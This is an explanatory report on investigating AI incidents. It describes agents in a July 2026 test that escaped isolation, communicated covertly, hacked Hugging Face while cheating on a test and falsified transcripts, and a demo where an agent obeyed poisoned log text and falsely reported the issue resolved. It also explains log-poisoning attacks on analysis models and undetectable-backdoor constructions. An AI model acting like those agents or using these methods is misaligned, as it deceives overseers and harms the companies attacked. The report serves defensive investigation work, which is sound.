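*AttnTrace* (Wang, Geng and colleagues, 2025) describes a faster way to score passages. As a language model writes, it calculates attention weights, which measure how much each token draws on the tokens before it. A passage that led to the output should have received a lot of attention, but averaging over all its tokens hides this because most of them matter little. AttnTrace averages only the few tokens with the highest weights. It also repeats the calculation on random subsets of the passages, because two copies of the same instruction would otherwise split the attention between them.

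On one set of questions, 95% of the passages AttnTrace picked were malicious, and it found 95% of the malicious passages. Both figures were 80% for TracLLM, an earlier method that works by removing passages. AttnTrace took about 10 seconds per case and TracLLM more than 100.

Investigators need access to a model's internals to read its attention weights. If they don't have it, Wang and colleagues suggest running the calculation on an open model such as Llama 3.1 8B. The scores then show which passages the open model attended to, though the manufacturer's assistant may have attended to others. The scores are good enough for deciding which of fifty passages to read first, but they would be weak evidence in a dispute with an insurer about what caused the edit.

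Asking the assistant which passage it relied on would be even quicker, but its answer is unreliable because injected text can contain instructions to cite the wrong source.

### A correct guess is not a finding

Investigators increasingly use language models to read long logs, so it matters whether the models report only what the logs support. Yun and colleagues tested this with records of the simulated banking agents. Before each tool call, the agents had noted which inputs they were relying on.

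In one case, an agent opened a bill that contained the recipient's account number. The log stored the bill under the address act-01.result. The agent then sent money to that account and cited "in-3" as the source of the account number. The researchers prepared two versions of the evidence. Both contained the tool log and the agent's note, but only the second had a table showing that in-3 referred to act-01.result.

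Both versions show that the account number was in the bill before the transfer, but only the second, which includes the table, shows that the agent cited the bill. Without the table, "in-3" could have meant the user's request or some other record, so an investigator should leave open what the agent cited. Claude Sonnet 4.6, one of two models that read the evidence, named the bill both times. That was correct, but without the table it was a guess, and a reader of its report could not have known that.

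In 28 of the study's 64 cases, the reader needed the table to identify the cited record. The other model was OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna.

| Reader | Table included? | Supported answers | Correctly left open | Unsupported claims | Unsupported claims that matched the full record |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | No | 0 | 2 | 26 | 22 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Yes | 24 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | No | 0 | 7 | 21 | 12 |
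| GPT-5.6 Luna | Yes | 21 | 0 | 5 | 0 |

(Luna's two remaining answers with the table were wrong without naming an unsupported record.)

If the researchers had scored Sonnet only against the full record, they would have credited it with 22 correct answers it had no basis for. When the table was missing, Sonnet located the account numbers and other values correctly in all 64 cases. Its errors came from filling in a link that the evidence didn't contain.

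Asking a second model would not have exposed all of these guesses, because in 11 cases without the table both models made the same unsupported claim, which happened to be right. A simple program that matched text and looked up entries in the table handled all 64 cases correctly, including those it had to leave open. Investigators should therefore use such a program to check a model's claims about whether an account number appears in a record or which record a label refers to.

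The researchers removed the table on purpose, so the study doesn't show how often real logs lack one. They also didn't test human investigators, who may guess too. The agent's note records the source the agent named, which may not be the one that influenced the agent. For the manufacturer, the equivalent of the table is a record of which file and version each numbered passage in the model's input came from.

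### Logs that reveal tampering

Investigators first have to copy the records before they expire. *When the AI lies to its own logs*, a practitioner's article on investigating AI incidents, says that many deployments usually keep the relevant data for seven to thirty days. Investigators may then have to convince a court or an insurer that nobody altered the records before or after they were copied.

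A hash chain makes alterations visible. The logging software calculates a code for each entry from the entry's text and the previous entry's code:

*h*ᵢ = H(*h*ᵢ₋₁ ‖ *e*ᵢ)

Here *e*ᵢ is the new entry, *h*ᵢ₋₁ is the previous code, ‖ joins the two, and H is the hash function. A toy version converts each entry to a number and starts with the code 5. It calculates each new code by multiplying the previous code by 7, adding the entry's number and keeping the last two digits.

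| Entry | Number | Code | Code if someone changes the second entry to 46 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clerk's question | 12 | 47 | 47 |
| Retrieved passage | 45 | 74 | 75 |
| Account edit | 30 | 48 | 55 |

Changing the passage changes its code and every later one, so an investigator who knows that the last code should be 48 can see that something is wrong. A forger could easily find other entries that lead to 48 with the toy function, but nobody knows a practical way to do this with a real hash function.

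An administrator who controls the whole log can still change an entry and recalculate all the codes after it. They could also delete the last hundred entries and leave a shorter chain that passes every check. The company therefore has to send the latest code regularly to someone the administrator doesn't control, such as an auditor or a separate cloud account.

A perfect chain shows only that the entries haven't changed since the software wrote them, not that they were true. *When the AI lies to its own logs* warns that an agent with permission to write to its own log can follow an injected instruction to omit or falsify records. For example, the manufacturer's assistant might record that the clerk had approved the new account number. The July 2026 intrusion involving OpenAI and Hugging Face also included falsified records. The usual precaution is to have separate software, which the agent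 can't reach, record each call as it passes.

A chain also cannot reveal events that never reached the log. The Copilot logs that lacked file names would have passed any test for tampering, because nobody had removed the names.

### Hostile text in the evidence

The manufacturer's endpoint log contains the attacker's instruction word for word, including the part about keeping the account change out of the reply. If the investigators ask a language model to summarise the log, that model also reads the instruction and might follow it, as the assistant did, by leaving the change out of its summary.

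The risk extends to ordinary security logs, which record things that outsiders write, such as web requests and attempted usernames. Pandey and Bhujang (2026), in *Poisoning the Watchtower*, added misleading text to log entries of simulated attacks and had GPT-4o mini, an older OpenAI model, analyse them. Plain orders to ignore earlier instructions never made the model label an attack harmless. But when the text imitated the log's formatting, 96% of the model's summaries left out the attack, played it down or dismissed it. The best of the three defences tested cut this to 27%. Summaries were more vulnerable than labels, perhaps because the model has more choice about what to include in a summary.

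An agent that can act on what it reads is more dangerous. At the DEF CON security conference in August 2026, the start-up Tenet demonstrated an attack in which a firewall blocked a malicious request and stored its text in a log. According to SecurityWeek's *‘Ghostjacking’ Attack Uses Poisoned Logs to Turn AI Agents Bad*, an analyst asked an AI agent to review the event, and the agent followed the instructions in the text, redirected the company's web domain and reported the problem as resolved. Tenet, which sells protection against such attacks, says the attack worked nine times out of ten against Claude Code.

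An investigator can reduce the risk by giving the reviewing model no tools that change anything, and by reading the original log entries around the harmful act. They can also search for the wrong account number without using a language model.

### Manipulation during training

Everything so far assumes that the attacker's text reached the model while people were using it. If an attacker instead manipulated the model during training, every request in the log may look ordinary.

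A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that a model shows only when its input contains a trigger. In *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026), for example, a trainer teaches a small model to name the capital of Peru correctly even when the user suggests a wrong city. In some of the training examples, the trainer adds a short, odd phrase and changes the answer to agree with the user. The model then answers correctly unless the phrase appears, so a tester would have to guess the phrase to find the backdoor.

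Logs can still help with a trigger like this one. If investigators know which answer was harmful and have its full input, they can remove parts of the input and rerun the model until the answer changes. Other triggers have no phrase to remove, because the attacker uses a style of writing or, in the attacks that *Localize-and-Detect* (2026) examines, a whole type of task.

Tracing the behaviour back to the training data is harder still. When a retrieval system gives a false answer, investigators can check the passages it retrieved. *Beware What You Autocomplete* (2026) points out that investigators have nothing comparable to check for code-completion models, because these models retrieve no passages and their developers don't keep the detailed training records needed for tracing.

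The planted examples may also be a tiny part of the data. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested models of different sizes and found that the number of poisoned documents an attacker needs stays about the same as the dataset grows. The largest dataset was more than 40 times the size of the smallest, so the poisoned documents made up a much smaller share of it. Investigators may be unable to clean the data even if they know how the attacker poisoned it. In *Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026), the poisoning still worked against 11 defences, including one in which another model rewrote every example.

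### Backdoors that no audit can find

In some cases, no practical inspection of the finished model can reveal a backdoor, as Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*.

They imagine a bank that pays an outside firm to train a model for approving loans. The firm returns an accurate model but keeps a secret key that lets it slightly alter any application, perhaps in the last digits of the amount, so that the model approves it. The firm could then sell this service to applicants. The bank's log would contain each altered application, but nothing in the log would look wrong.

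The paper has two main results, which differ in what the bank may inspect. In the black-box case, the bank can only give the model inputs and look at its outputs. The firm can add a backdoor to any model with a digital signature, a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce but others can check. The backdoored model changes its decision when certain details of the application form a valid signature. Without the key, nobody can feasibly find even one application on which the backdoored model and the original disagree. Someone who could read the model's internal workings might notice the signature check.

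In the white-box case, the bank sees everything, including the weights and the training data. Here the proof covers narrower types of model. One of them, called random Fourier features, turns an input *x* into many numbers of the form

cos(2π(*g* · *x* + *b*))

where *g* and *b* are random, and then learns how to weigh these numbers to reach a yes or a no. The dishonest firm follows the normal training procedure but chooses each *g* so that its product with the secret key *k* is very close to a whole number plus one half. Adding *k* to an application then shifts the angle by half a turn. Since cos(2π(*t* + ½)) = −cos(2π*t*), every number changes sign and the decision flips. The chosen values of *g* look random to anyone without the key, and telling them from truly random ones would require solving a mathematical problem that cryptographers believe is too hard for any efficient method.

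In this version, the same key *k* works on every application. An investigator who somehow obtained the original and altered versions of one application could recover *k* by subtracting one from the other.

The result depends on several assumptions:

- The trainer is dishonest and controls the random choices made in training. Someone who only slips documents into the training data does not have this control.
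- The underlying mathematical problems really are hard, and the auditor has limited computing time.
- In the white-box case, the model is a classifier with a single hidden layer. *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026) notes that the 2022 paper left the question open for models in general.

The manufacturer's assistant runs on a large language model, so the white-box proof doesn't apply to it. Other researchers have since extended the idea to language models using a technique that hides how a program works, but *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) describes this technique as still impractical.

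### Replies to the 2022 result

Later papers have made the threat look more practical in some ways and weaker in others. In *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features*, Collins, Cumberland and colleagues (2026) built the white-box version with two ordinary numerical programming libraries, which shows that the attack needs no specialist tools. Their statistical tests found no difference between backdoored and clean models. This result adds less to the case that the backdoor is undetectable, because a better test might find a difference, and they did not attempt to reproduce the argument that rules out better tests.

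Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, found that the backdoor in random Fourier features is weak. Someone without the key can efficiently find changes to an input that work even better, so the dishonest firm gains no special power over the model. They also present a stronger construction for networks with many layers, where even unlimited computing power would barely help an auditor tell the backdoored networks from honest ones. It requires a first layer that is a fixed random matrix that compresses the input, and later layers that limit how much they stretch or shrink differences. Unlike the first backdoor, this one lets someone with the key make two very different inputs produce almost the same output.

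A company may not need to find a backdoor to disable it. Goldwasser and colleagues proposed that the customer could supply the random numbers for training and require proof that the trainer used them. The customer could also add random noise to each input, which might disrupt the small alteration that triggers the backdoor. This fails if the attacker knows how much noise to expect and makes a larger alteration. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) showed that it is sometimes possible to remove a backdoor, with a mathematical guarantee, without detecting it. The method works only when the correct answers have certain kinds of structure.

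One result favours defenders when the attacker can only poison data. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, considers backdoors that enter a model only through the labels of its training examples. If training on those examples teaches the model to recognise the trigger, the same training can teach a defender's model to recognise it. A defender who has the model's weights and as many labelled examples as the attacker used can therefore reconstruct the rule for what counts as a trigger. In tests on four language models, Kaneko found no backdoor that both worked for the attacker and resisted reconstruction.

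This does not help a company that doesn't know its model contains a backdoor, because the defender needs examples of inputs that trigger it. Kaneko expects these to come from deliberate testing and analysis of past incidents, and the harmless examples to come from ordinary logs. An attacker who used the trigger once, to change one account number, would leave investigators with only one example of a triggering input.

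## Who knew what, and when, in the July 2026 OpenAI and Hugging Face intrusion?

In July 2026, AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI was testing how well its agents could exploit software flaws, and the agents attacked Hugging Face while trying to cheat on the test. Unlike in the supplier fraud, no outsider had manipulated a model. The case matters here because both companies published what their monitoring detected and when their staff acted on it.

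OpenAI ran the test, called ExploitGym, in an environment meant to cut agents off from the internet and from each other. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full ability. The agents found they could leave messages for each other on an internal server that supplied software packages. According to *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), about 1,200 agents used the main message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. Most ran on a research model that OpenAI never intended to release, and about 5% ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

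### OpenAI's warnings

Besides gaps in recording and detection, a warning can fail at interpretation, when someone notices the activity but misunderstands it, or at escalation, when someone understands it but doesn't get word to people who would stop it.

The dates below come from the technical report OpenAI published on 26 August 2026. The last column is an interpretation of that report, since OpenAI did not classify its failures this way.

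| Date | What people or tools noticed | What OpenAI did | Main failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 26 May | A team saw an agent using a message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission | Security leaders did not learn what it meant | Escalation |
| 27 June | A security tool flagged a scan of the research network | Investigated and let the test continue | Interpretation and escalation |
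| 5 July | After an outage, responders found that someone had taken over the package server | Rebuilt the server and resumed testing on 7 July | Interpretation and escalation |
| 8 to 13 July | No alert in OpenAI's timeline | Nothing | Detection |
| 17 July | Hugging Face had announced an intrusion | Asked whether OpenAI's own data was affected | Detection |
| 19 July | A security tool flagged unusual account activity | Began stopping the test five and a half hours later | Late detection |
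| 20 July | Responders found Hugging Face credentials in the agents' files | Informed Hugging Face | None |

A lack of records was not the main failure at any of these dates. OpenAI was later able to date the agents' first file on the package server to 20 April and their first message to 12 May, but nobody seems to have noticed either at the time.

The team had its best early chance to stop the agents in May, when it saw them communicating with each other and accessing the internet, the two behaviours that mattered in July. But it saw this during training, in different work from the later test, and OpenAI does not explain in its report what the team did with the information.

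On 27 June, responders traced the network scan to an ExploitGym test and found that the agents were using the package server as a message board and as a way into other parts of the network. The on-call staff still advised that there was no need to stop the test. A network scan may have seemed less alarming because the agents' job was to hack software. The agents had gained administrator access to the server on 26 June, but OpenAI does not mention anyone finding this until 5 July in its account.

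An outage led responders to the takeover. The agents had used the server so heavily that it stopped working late on 4 July. The next day, responders found an unauthorised user and changes that gave the agents lasting control. They took the server offline, kept a copy of its storage and revoked the agents' credentials.

By then OpenAI had nearly all the facts it needed, but they were spread among different people. The leaders responsible for incident response did not know about the message board or understand its importance, although responders had described it eight days earlier. They treated the problem as a compromised server and repaired it. The repair erased the message board, but the agents still had the same reasons to build one. The agents were back on the internet just after midnight UTC on 8 July and had a new board by that afternoon.

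OpenAI's technical report says these missed warnings "could have triggered an earlier response", while OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), published the same day, says they "should have". The second wording is closer to an admission that staff made a mistake given the information they had.

### Eleven days without an alert

The next alert came eleven and a half days after the agents returned to the internet on 8 July. In that time they ran commands on dozens of Hugging Face's servers, took credentials and downloaded private code.

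OpenAI had a record of the intrusion as it happened, in transcripts that included the agents' reasoning. One agent wrote that attacking Hugging Face with a leaked credential was "arguably unauthorized", and then went on to consider its goal. OpenAI also had software that checks such reasoning for signs of misbehaviour. The company ran it on many training runs and on most of its internal coding agents, but not on these tests.

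Good coverage of coding agents helped little, because the intrusion came from agents that were being tested with fewer safeguards and had been instructed to hack something. A company that weighted its coverage by expected harm would have made these tests a high priority.

Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July without knowing who was responsible. The next day, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as an ordinary customer to find out whether the intruder had reached OpenAI's data, although OpenAI's own transcripts already described the attack.

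The alert on 19 July came from a security tool that flagged unusual calls by accounts connected with the package server. The calls were part of the agents' activity on OpenAI's own infrastructure after 13 July, which played no part in the attack on Hugging Face. If the agents had left OpenAI's systems alone that week, OpenAI might have learned of its role from Hugging Face instead.

The alert at 12:03 UTC was correct, but responders did not begin stopping the tests until 17:37, about five and a half hours later. In that time, agents read 956 secrets from a store of passwords and keys, including credentials for the security tool's own sensors, and created a new administrator account.

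On 20 July, OpenAI's responders found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored with another company, and contacted Hugging Face to have them replaced. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them while investigating its own intrusion, and had also found the name of OpenAI's package server and the same outside storage account. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) identifies this exchange as the moment OpenAI learned it was responsible. Neither company's records had been enough to connect the two incidents, but the companies connected them within a day by comparing a few credentials and names. OpenAI announced its involvement on 21 July.

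### How Hugging Face noticed

Hugging Face uses language models to separate real signals from routine noise in its security telemetry. In its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the company says this system raised the alarm after connecting several signals that pointed to a break-in.

The agents first obtained secrets from Hugging Face's production systems early on Saturday 11 July. Hugging Face cut off their access on Monday 13 July, according to Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*. The disclosure does not give the time of the first alert, so it is hard to tell how much of those two days passed before detection.

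Hugging Face wrote that the intruder had moved through its systems "over a weekend", and that the company had since improved its alerting so that a serious signal reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week. This suggests that an alert came in over the weekend and nobody responded to it right away. If so, Hugging Face's detection worked but its escalation was slow.

The daily counts of the agents' actions show how damaging a weekend delay could be. Noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* takes these counts from Hugging Face's later report.

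| Day | Actions | Main activity |
|---|---|---|
| Thursday 9 July | 3,779 | Setting up a base outside OpenAI |
| Friday 10 July | 1,135 | Looking for targets |
| Saturday 11 July | 7,677 | Spreading through Hugging Face's systems |
| Sunday 12 July | 3,892 | Reaching the internal network and source code |
| Monday 13 July | 1,130 | Copying data, keeping access and cleaning up |

About 44% of all the actions fell on the Saturday. OpenAI says the agents took less than 13 hours to go from running commands on one part of Hugging Face's system to having administrator-level access in several. An analyst who opened the alert on Monday morning would have been too late to prevent the main damage.

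### Reconstructing 17,600 actions

The counts add up to 17,613 actions. Hugging Face's *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion*, an interactive replay of the incident, sorts them into about 6,280 groups. That was too many log entries to read closely within a few days, so Hugging Face used language models to put the events in order, list the credentials the intruder had touched and separate real damage from decoy activity. The company says this took hours instead of the usual days.

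In its disclosure, Hugging Face calls its source the attacker's action log but does not explain how it obtained the log. Hugging Face already had more than 17,000 events on 16 July, four days before OpenAI connected the two investigations, so the log did not come from OpenAI. The log also begins on 9 July, when the agents were still working from another company's servers, so Hugging Face's monitoring of its own production systems cannot be the only source. The agents had passed commands and results through a public dataset on Hugging Face's site, and files like these may have supplied some of the events that this monitoring did not cover.

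A log recovered in this way may be incomplete. Dubach's summary of Hugging Face's account puts the first recovered command run with full administrator rights on an outside server at 04:01 on 9 July. OpenAI's timeline puts the first commands on an outside server at 08:30 and the first confirmed administrator access at 11:34. An investigator with only one timeline would have had no reason to suspect a difference. The companies may have been counting different events, or OpenAI's records may lack the earlier ones.

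The number of actions is also a poor measure of harm. Most of them failed, according to Fortune (2026). Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's technical account, told the magazine that the agent had made every destructive request to the cloud service with a setting that only simulates the result. A reviewer who counted command names without reading the arguments would have reported destruction that never happened.

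### Why commercial models refused to help

Hugging Face first sent the log to leading commercial models. The providers' safety filters blocked requests that contained the intruder's commands and malicious code, which a model has to read to analyse an intrusion. Hugging Face says the filters could not tell an incident responder from an attacker.

Hugging Face switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that it ran on its own computers. This also kept the stolen credentials in the log from leaving the company. Hugging Face advises companies to choose and check a model they can run themselves before an incident. It does not conclude that providers should remove their filters.

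The investigators who later worked at OpenAI had the same trouble with GPT-5.6 Sol until OpenAI gave them access without the filters. Few companies could get such an exception from their provider on a weekend. The manufacturer's investigators would probably have less trouble, because a paragraph about a supplier's bank account looks much less dangerous than attack code, but they can't be sure until they try it with a similar file.

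A fast analysis by a suitable model can still be wrong, and Hugging Face's disclosure gives no error rate for GLM-5.2's work. Wijk and colleagues were more open about the problems with their own analysis. One of their analysis agents missed a large amount of data in an early chart. Another reported differences between two sets of transcripts that did not exist. A third described a deceptive change to Hugging Face's code without making clear that it was malicious. The model doing the analysis was also one of the two that took part in the attack, and the investigators could not rule out that it had misled them.

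### Six days at OpenAI

Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work for METR, the evaluation organisation that also tested OpenAI's internal monitoring. Ryan Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, an AI safety research group. They spent six days at OpenAI over three visits between 29 July and 16 August. METR took no payment, but OpenAI provided free use of its models, worth about $400,000.

The investigators eventually had about 1,300 transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files from the agents' main message board. At first they had only about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had chosen by searching for signs of the intrusion. That search could have missed agents that used the board without attacking anyone. For the third visit, OpenAI supplied nearly 1,200 transcripts, chosen with a simple search for any contact with the board, and the investigators substantially revised their report.

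The investigators also estimated how complete this evidence was. They picked 100 messages at random from the board and searched the transcripts for the action that had written each one. They estimated that they had a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the board. This is the same method as testing telemetry coverage with known events, except that the agents had supplied the events. It can't reveal activity that left no message on that board, and both OpenAI and the investigators found some communication elsewhere.

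Wijk and colleagues estimate that agents had falsified parts of roughly 7% of the transcripts, in small experiments that were easy to spot. The true share is probably somewhat higher, because their automated search missed several cases they found in other ways. OpenAI writes that no attempt it observed changed the logs its graders and monitors use. Both statements can be true if the transcripts and those logs are separate records.

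The message board and Hugging Face's evidence also support the main account of the intrusion, so falsification on this scale doesn't undermine it. But to prove a disputed action, investigators need a second record, such as the receiving company's log, even if the first record is protected by a hash chain.

### Limits of the outside investigation

OpenAI and the investigators agreed on seven questions, which covered which models took part, what instructions they had, what they did and why, and whether they worked together or hid their actions. The agreement did not cover how well OpenAI's safeguards worked, how far the security breach extended, or how OpenAI had investigated and responded. It also excluded the behaviour in May and the attack on OpenAI's own systems after 13 July. The agreed period began on 26 June, but almost all the transcripts date from 7 July or later.

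The investigation is therefore good evidence of what the agents did but poor evidence of what OpenAI's staff knew. OpenAI hired the security company CrowdStrike to validate its key findings, and Hugging Face's account supports the dates of the attack and the exchange on 20 July. Readers still have to rely on OpenAI's account of the warnings in May, June and early July.

OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the published report, apart from a general description of the terms. It limited direct quotations from the agents' reasoning to thirty. Wijk and colleagues state that OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where they noted it. They could not run the research model or search OpenAI's systems themselves, so they had to ask for each set of data.

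Outsiders had called for broader disclosure before the investigation began. Fortune (2026) reported on 24 July that AI executives wanted OpenAI to release more details. ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack* reports that Clement Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, asked the next day for details that others in the industry could study. OpenAI had replied to the earlier calls that it was conducting a thorough review with outside advisers and would publish a technical report. The August report provides much of the detail they wanted, but researchers elsewhere can't check it against the full transcripts.

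Wijk and colleagues defend the arrangement as a strong precedent and say that OpenAI was forthcoming with data and answers. They also acknowledge a conflict of interest, because they worried that a company might refuse outside investigators in future if this report caused it too much trouble. They say this affected some of their edits, but they stand by their conclusions. Still, an investigator who depends on a company's goodwill for access has a reason to be lenient, and a narrow list of questions makes leniency harder for readers to detect.

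### Testing a control after the event

OpenAI also tested whether safeguards it had not used would have caught the agents. One of them, auto-review, is part of its programming product Codex. When an agent attempts a tool call that needs special permission, a second model reviews the call first and can block it or ask the user. In preliminary experiments, OpenAI ran auto-review over transcripts from the incident and found that it would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each one.

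This kind of test is a retrospective replay, in which a company runs old records through a control that was switched off or did not exist at the time. The manufacturer could do the same by buying a detector after the supplier's letter arrived and running it on the clerk's request. An alert would show that the log contained enough information to recognise the attack, and that this detector could do so. OpenAI's result similarly shows only that the dangerous actions were visible in the records and that leaving auto-review off removed a real chance of stopping them.

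The replay doesn't show how often auto-review would have raised false alarms, because OpenAI reports no results for harmless transcripts from the same tests. False alarms are a particular concern in ExploitGym because agents that follow the rules also write attack code. OpenAI says its filters for dangerous cybersecurity requests would have flagged the test's high-risk answers as unsafe. A filter that flags agents for doing their assigned task can't help responders find the agents attacking another company.

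Agents using the message board were also rare at first. Wijk and colleagues write that the tests launched tens of thousands of agents and that over 50 had found the main board within a few hours of its first message. Even a 1% false positive rate could therefore have made most early alerts false.

A replay also can't show what people would have done with an alert. OpenAI's stronger claim is that the current version of the software that reads agents' reasoning would have paged the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. But on 27 June the company had a correct alert, investigated it and had a largely accurate explanation, yet the test continued. Under rules OpenAI has adopted since then, responders should pause the activity after a severe alert unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. Response exercises could show whether they would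 follow that rule during an expensive test.

The current monitor also differs from the one OpenAI had in July, because during its investigation OpenAI improved the monitor's ability to catch the kinds of behaviour seen in the incident. Success on the same incident is therefore much less informative, as it is when a detector is tested on attacks like those in its training data. Even if the claim is true, it may be a poor guide to the next incident, which could involve different behaviour.

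The agents in the old transcripts ran without auto-review. If it had blocked an agent's first dangerous call, the rest of the transcript might have been different. The agent might have given up, in which case one block could have prevented the whole attack. But these agents rarely gave up, and they shared what they learned, so they might have found a kind of action that auto-review allowed. Counting the later actions that auto-review would have flagged can't show which outcome was more likely.

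To learn how agents respond to a control, a company has to run them again with the control switched on. OpenAI did this with a different safeguard, the instructions and software that ChatGPT uses in production. It built a new test of how often a model compromises infrastructure during ExploitGym tasks, and found that the safeguard could reduce the rate more than a hundredfold. This is better evidence of prevention than a replay. However, OpenAI describes some of this work as preliminary, and the agents may have been in a simpler setting than the crowded message board of July.

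OpenAI could make the replay more informative by running the monitor, as it existed on 8 July, on every transcript from that week, including those of agents that behaved well. It could then publish the time of the first correct alert and the number of false alerts that came before. The transcripts from May would be a further test if nobody had used them to improve the monitor.

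## How are incident response plans tested, and what do the tests show?

When the supplier's letter arrived, someone at the manufacturer had to decide whether to switch off the assistant, stop the next payment run and call a lawyer. An incident response plan sets out in advance who takes charge, what they may shut down and whom they must tell. Many companies have a plan for stolen passwords and infected computers. Responding to an AI-specific attack takes some extra steps, and a company has to test them to know whether they work.

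### What an AI incident adds to the plan

NIST's general guide to incident response, *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025), defines an incident to include anything that endangers the integrity of information "without lawful authority". The account edit counts as an incident because the attacker had no authority to order it, even though the assistant had permission to make it.

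The guide divides the work into six functions: govern, identify, protect, detect, respond and recover. The 2012 edition described a cycle in which a separate team handled a rare, narrow incident within a day or two and then reviewed it. Recovery now often takes weeks or months, so Nelson and colleagues advise sharing lessons as soon as someone identifies them. They also left out detailed instructions for responders, because these change too often and vary too much between organisations for one document to cover.

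The Coalition for Secure AI's *AI Incident Response Framework, V1.0* (2025) gives many of those details for AI systems. The table applies its main additions to the supplier case and also lists two steps the manufacturer would need: undoing the edit and finding other affected sessions.

| Step | In an ordinary intrusion | In the supplier case |
|---|---|---|
| Preserve evidence | Copy disks and server logs | Copy the prompts, the search index, the documents and the assistant's saved notes |
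| Stop the harm | Disconnect a computer or reset a password | Withdraw the tool that edits supplier records, or the assistant's credentials for the finance database |
| Return to a safe state | Restore a backup | Remove the file, rebuild the index and restore the old account number from the database's history |
| Find everyone affected | Look for the same malicious program on other computers | Look for every session in which the model read the file or a note that came from it |

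Rolling back the model helps when an update or poisoned training data caused the problem. It would not have helped the manufacturer, because the earlier model would have read the same file. Rolling back the document store would have removed the file along with five weeks of legitimate documents.

Guidance conflicts on the order of these steps. Microsoft tells responders to stop ongoing harm first and investigate in parallel, while the Coalition for Secure AI says to make forensic copies before containment. The order matters only when an action destroys evidence. The manufacturer should withdraw the tool at once, since that erases nothing. Responders need to copy the assistant's memory before clearing it, because clearing it could erase the only link between two sessions.

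The plan also has to name who can order a shutdown. In the Coalition's sample chart, the incident commander is accountable for taking a model offline and an engineer does the work, after consulting the lawyers. The chart omits the finance department, which the manufacturer would have to add because only finance can stop a payment run.

Microsoft divides its own response into three stages. Responders try to reduce the harm within an hour, look for related cases over the next 24 hours, and then work on a lasting fix. They keep watching after each stage, because one clean run doesn't prove that the fix worked. If the assistant followed the planted instruction in a quarter of runs before the fix, responders would need 11 clean runs in a row to have less than a 5% chance of accepting a useless fix.

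### Walking through a playbook

A playbook is a prepared set of steps for one kind of incident. The Coalition's framework includes six samples. The closest match for the supplier case deals with prompt injection through several channels:

1. Software scans users' prompts, retrieved documents and the agent's configuration for known attack patterns.
2. If it finds nothing, the playbook ends.
3. If it finds an injection, the next step depends on where the text came from. For a user's prompt, responders suspend the session and review it. For retrieved text, they apply stricter checks to the document or remove its content. For the agent's configuration, they take the agent offline.
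4. The security team receives an alert with the trace.
5. Someone records the incident, and the playbook ends.

On the day of the edit, the manufacturer would probably have stopped at step 2, because the instruction looked much like a normal business letter. After the supplier's letter, responders could have started at step 3 and removed the file. They would then have alerted the security team, recorded the incident and finished without correcting the wrong account number in the database.

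The playbook has no steps for undoing a tool call, finding other affected sessions, or copying the document before changing it. For retrieved text, it also leaves the agent's tools on. Other parts of the framework cover evidence and tools, but a responder in a hurry may read only the playbook. The manufacturer could borrow from two of the other samples. One temporarily removes a suspicious item from the search index, and the other gives analysts a snapshot of the agent's memory.

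The samples use CACAO, a standard format meant to let software carry out some of the steps. But the prompt injection sample contains "decision" steps, and the framework's own list of CACAO step types has "if" and "switch" instead. Software that enforces the standard would probably reject the sample, so a company that plans to automate it should try loading it before an incident.

### Four ways to test a plan

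| Test | What happens | What it can reveal | What it takes for granted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Document review | Someone compares the plan with the company's systems and tools | Missing steps, old phone numbers, systems with no owner | Staff can follow the plan, and the records exist |
| Tabletop exercise | Responders talk through an invented incident | Unclear authority and disagreements about when to escalate | The records exist |
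| Technical drill on a copy | Responders investigate and contain a staged attack on a copy of the system | Whether they can find sessions, withdraw tools and restore the index, and how long it takes | The live system keeps the same records as the copy |
| Unannounced seeded attack | A few people plant a harmless attack in the live system and tell nobody else | Whether a detector flags it, an analyst acts and the evidence survives | Real attacks resemble the test |

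Only the drill and the seeded attack test whether the evidence exists. In a tabletop exercise, the facilitator might hand out a card with the text of the planted instruction for responders to discuss, so a company that had never switched on text logging could pass. One remedy is to make responders retrieve a real record of the same kind, such as the full input of a request from five weeks ago, before they get the card.

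Tabletop exercises are better for practising decisions that would be too disruptive to test on a working business, such as stopping all payments at the end of a month. Staff can also use them to rehearse a decision like OpenAI's in June 2026, when staff investigated a correct alert and let the test continue. The Coalition for Secure AI recommends a tabletop exercise every quarter, each with a different type of scenario. It also recommends simulated attacks, such as prompt injection, and technical drills that measure response times.

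A drill on a copy of the system lets responders practise things that would be dangerous on the live one, such as deleting and rebuilding the index. But engineers often switch on extra logging in a test system to help them find faults. The copy then has evidence that the live system would lack, so the organisers need to match the live system's logging and retention settings.

Testing with an unannounced attack needs more care. Besides using a fictitious supplier, the manufacturer could let one senior manager stop the test and could keep a list of every planted file. Without the list, someone who finds a forgotten test file a year later might mistake it for evidence of a real attack.

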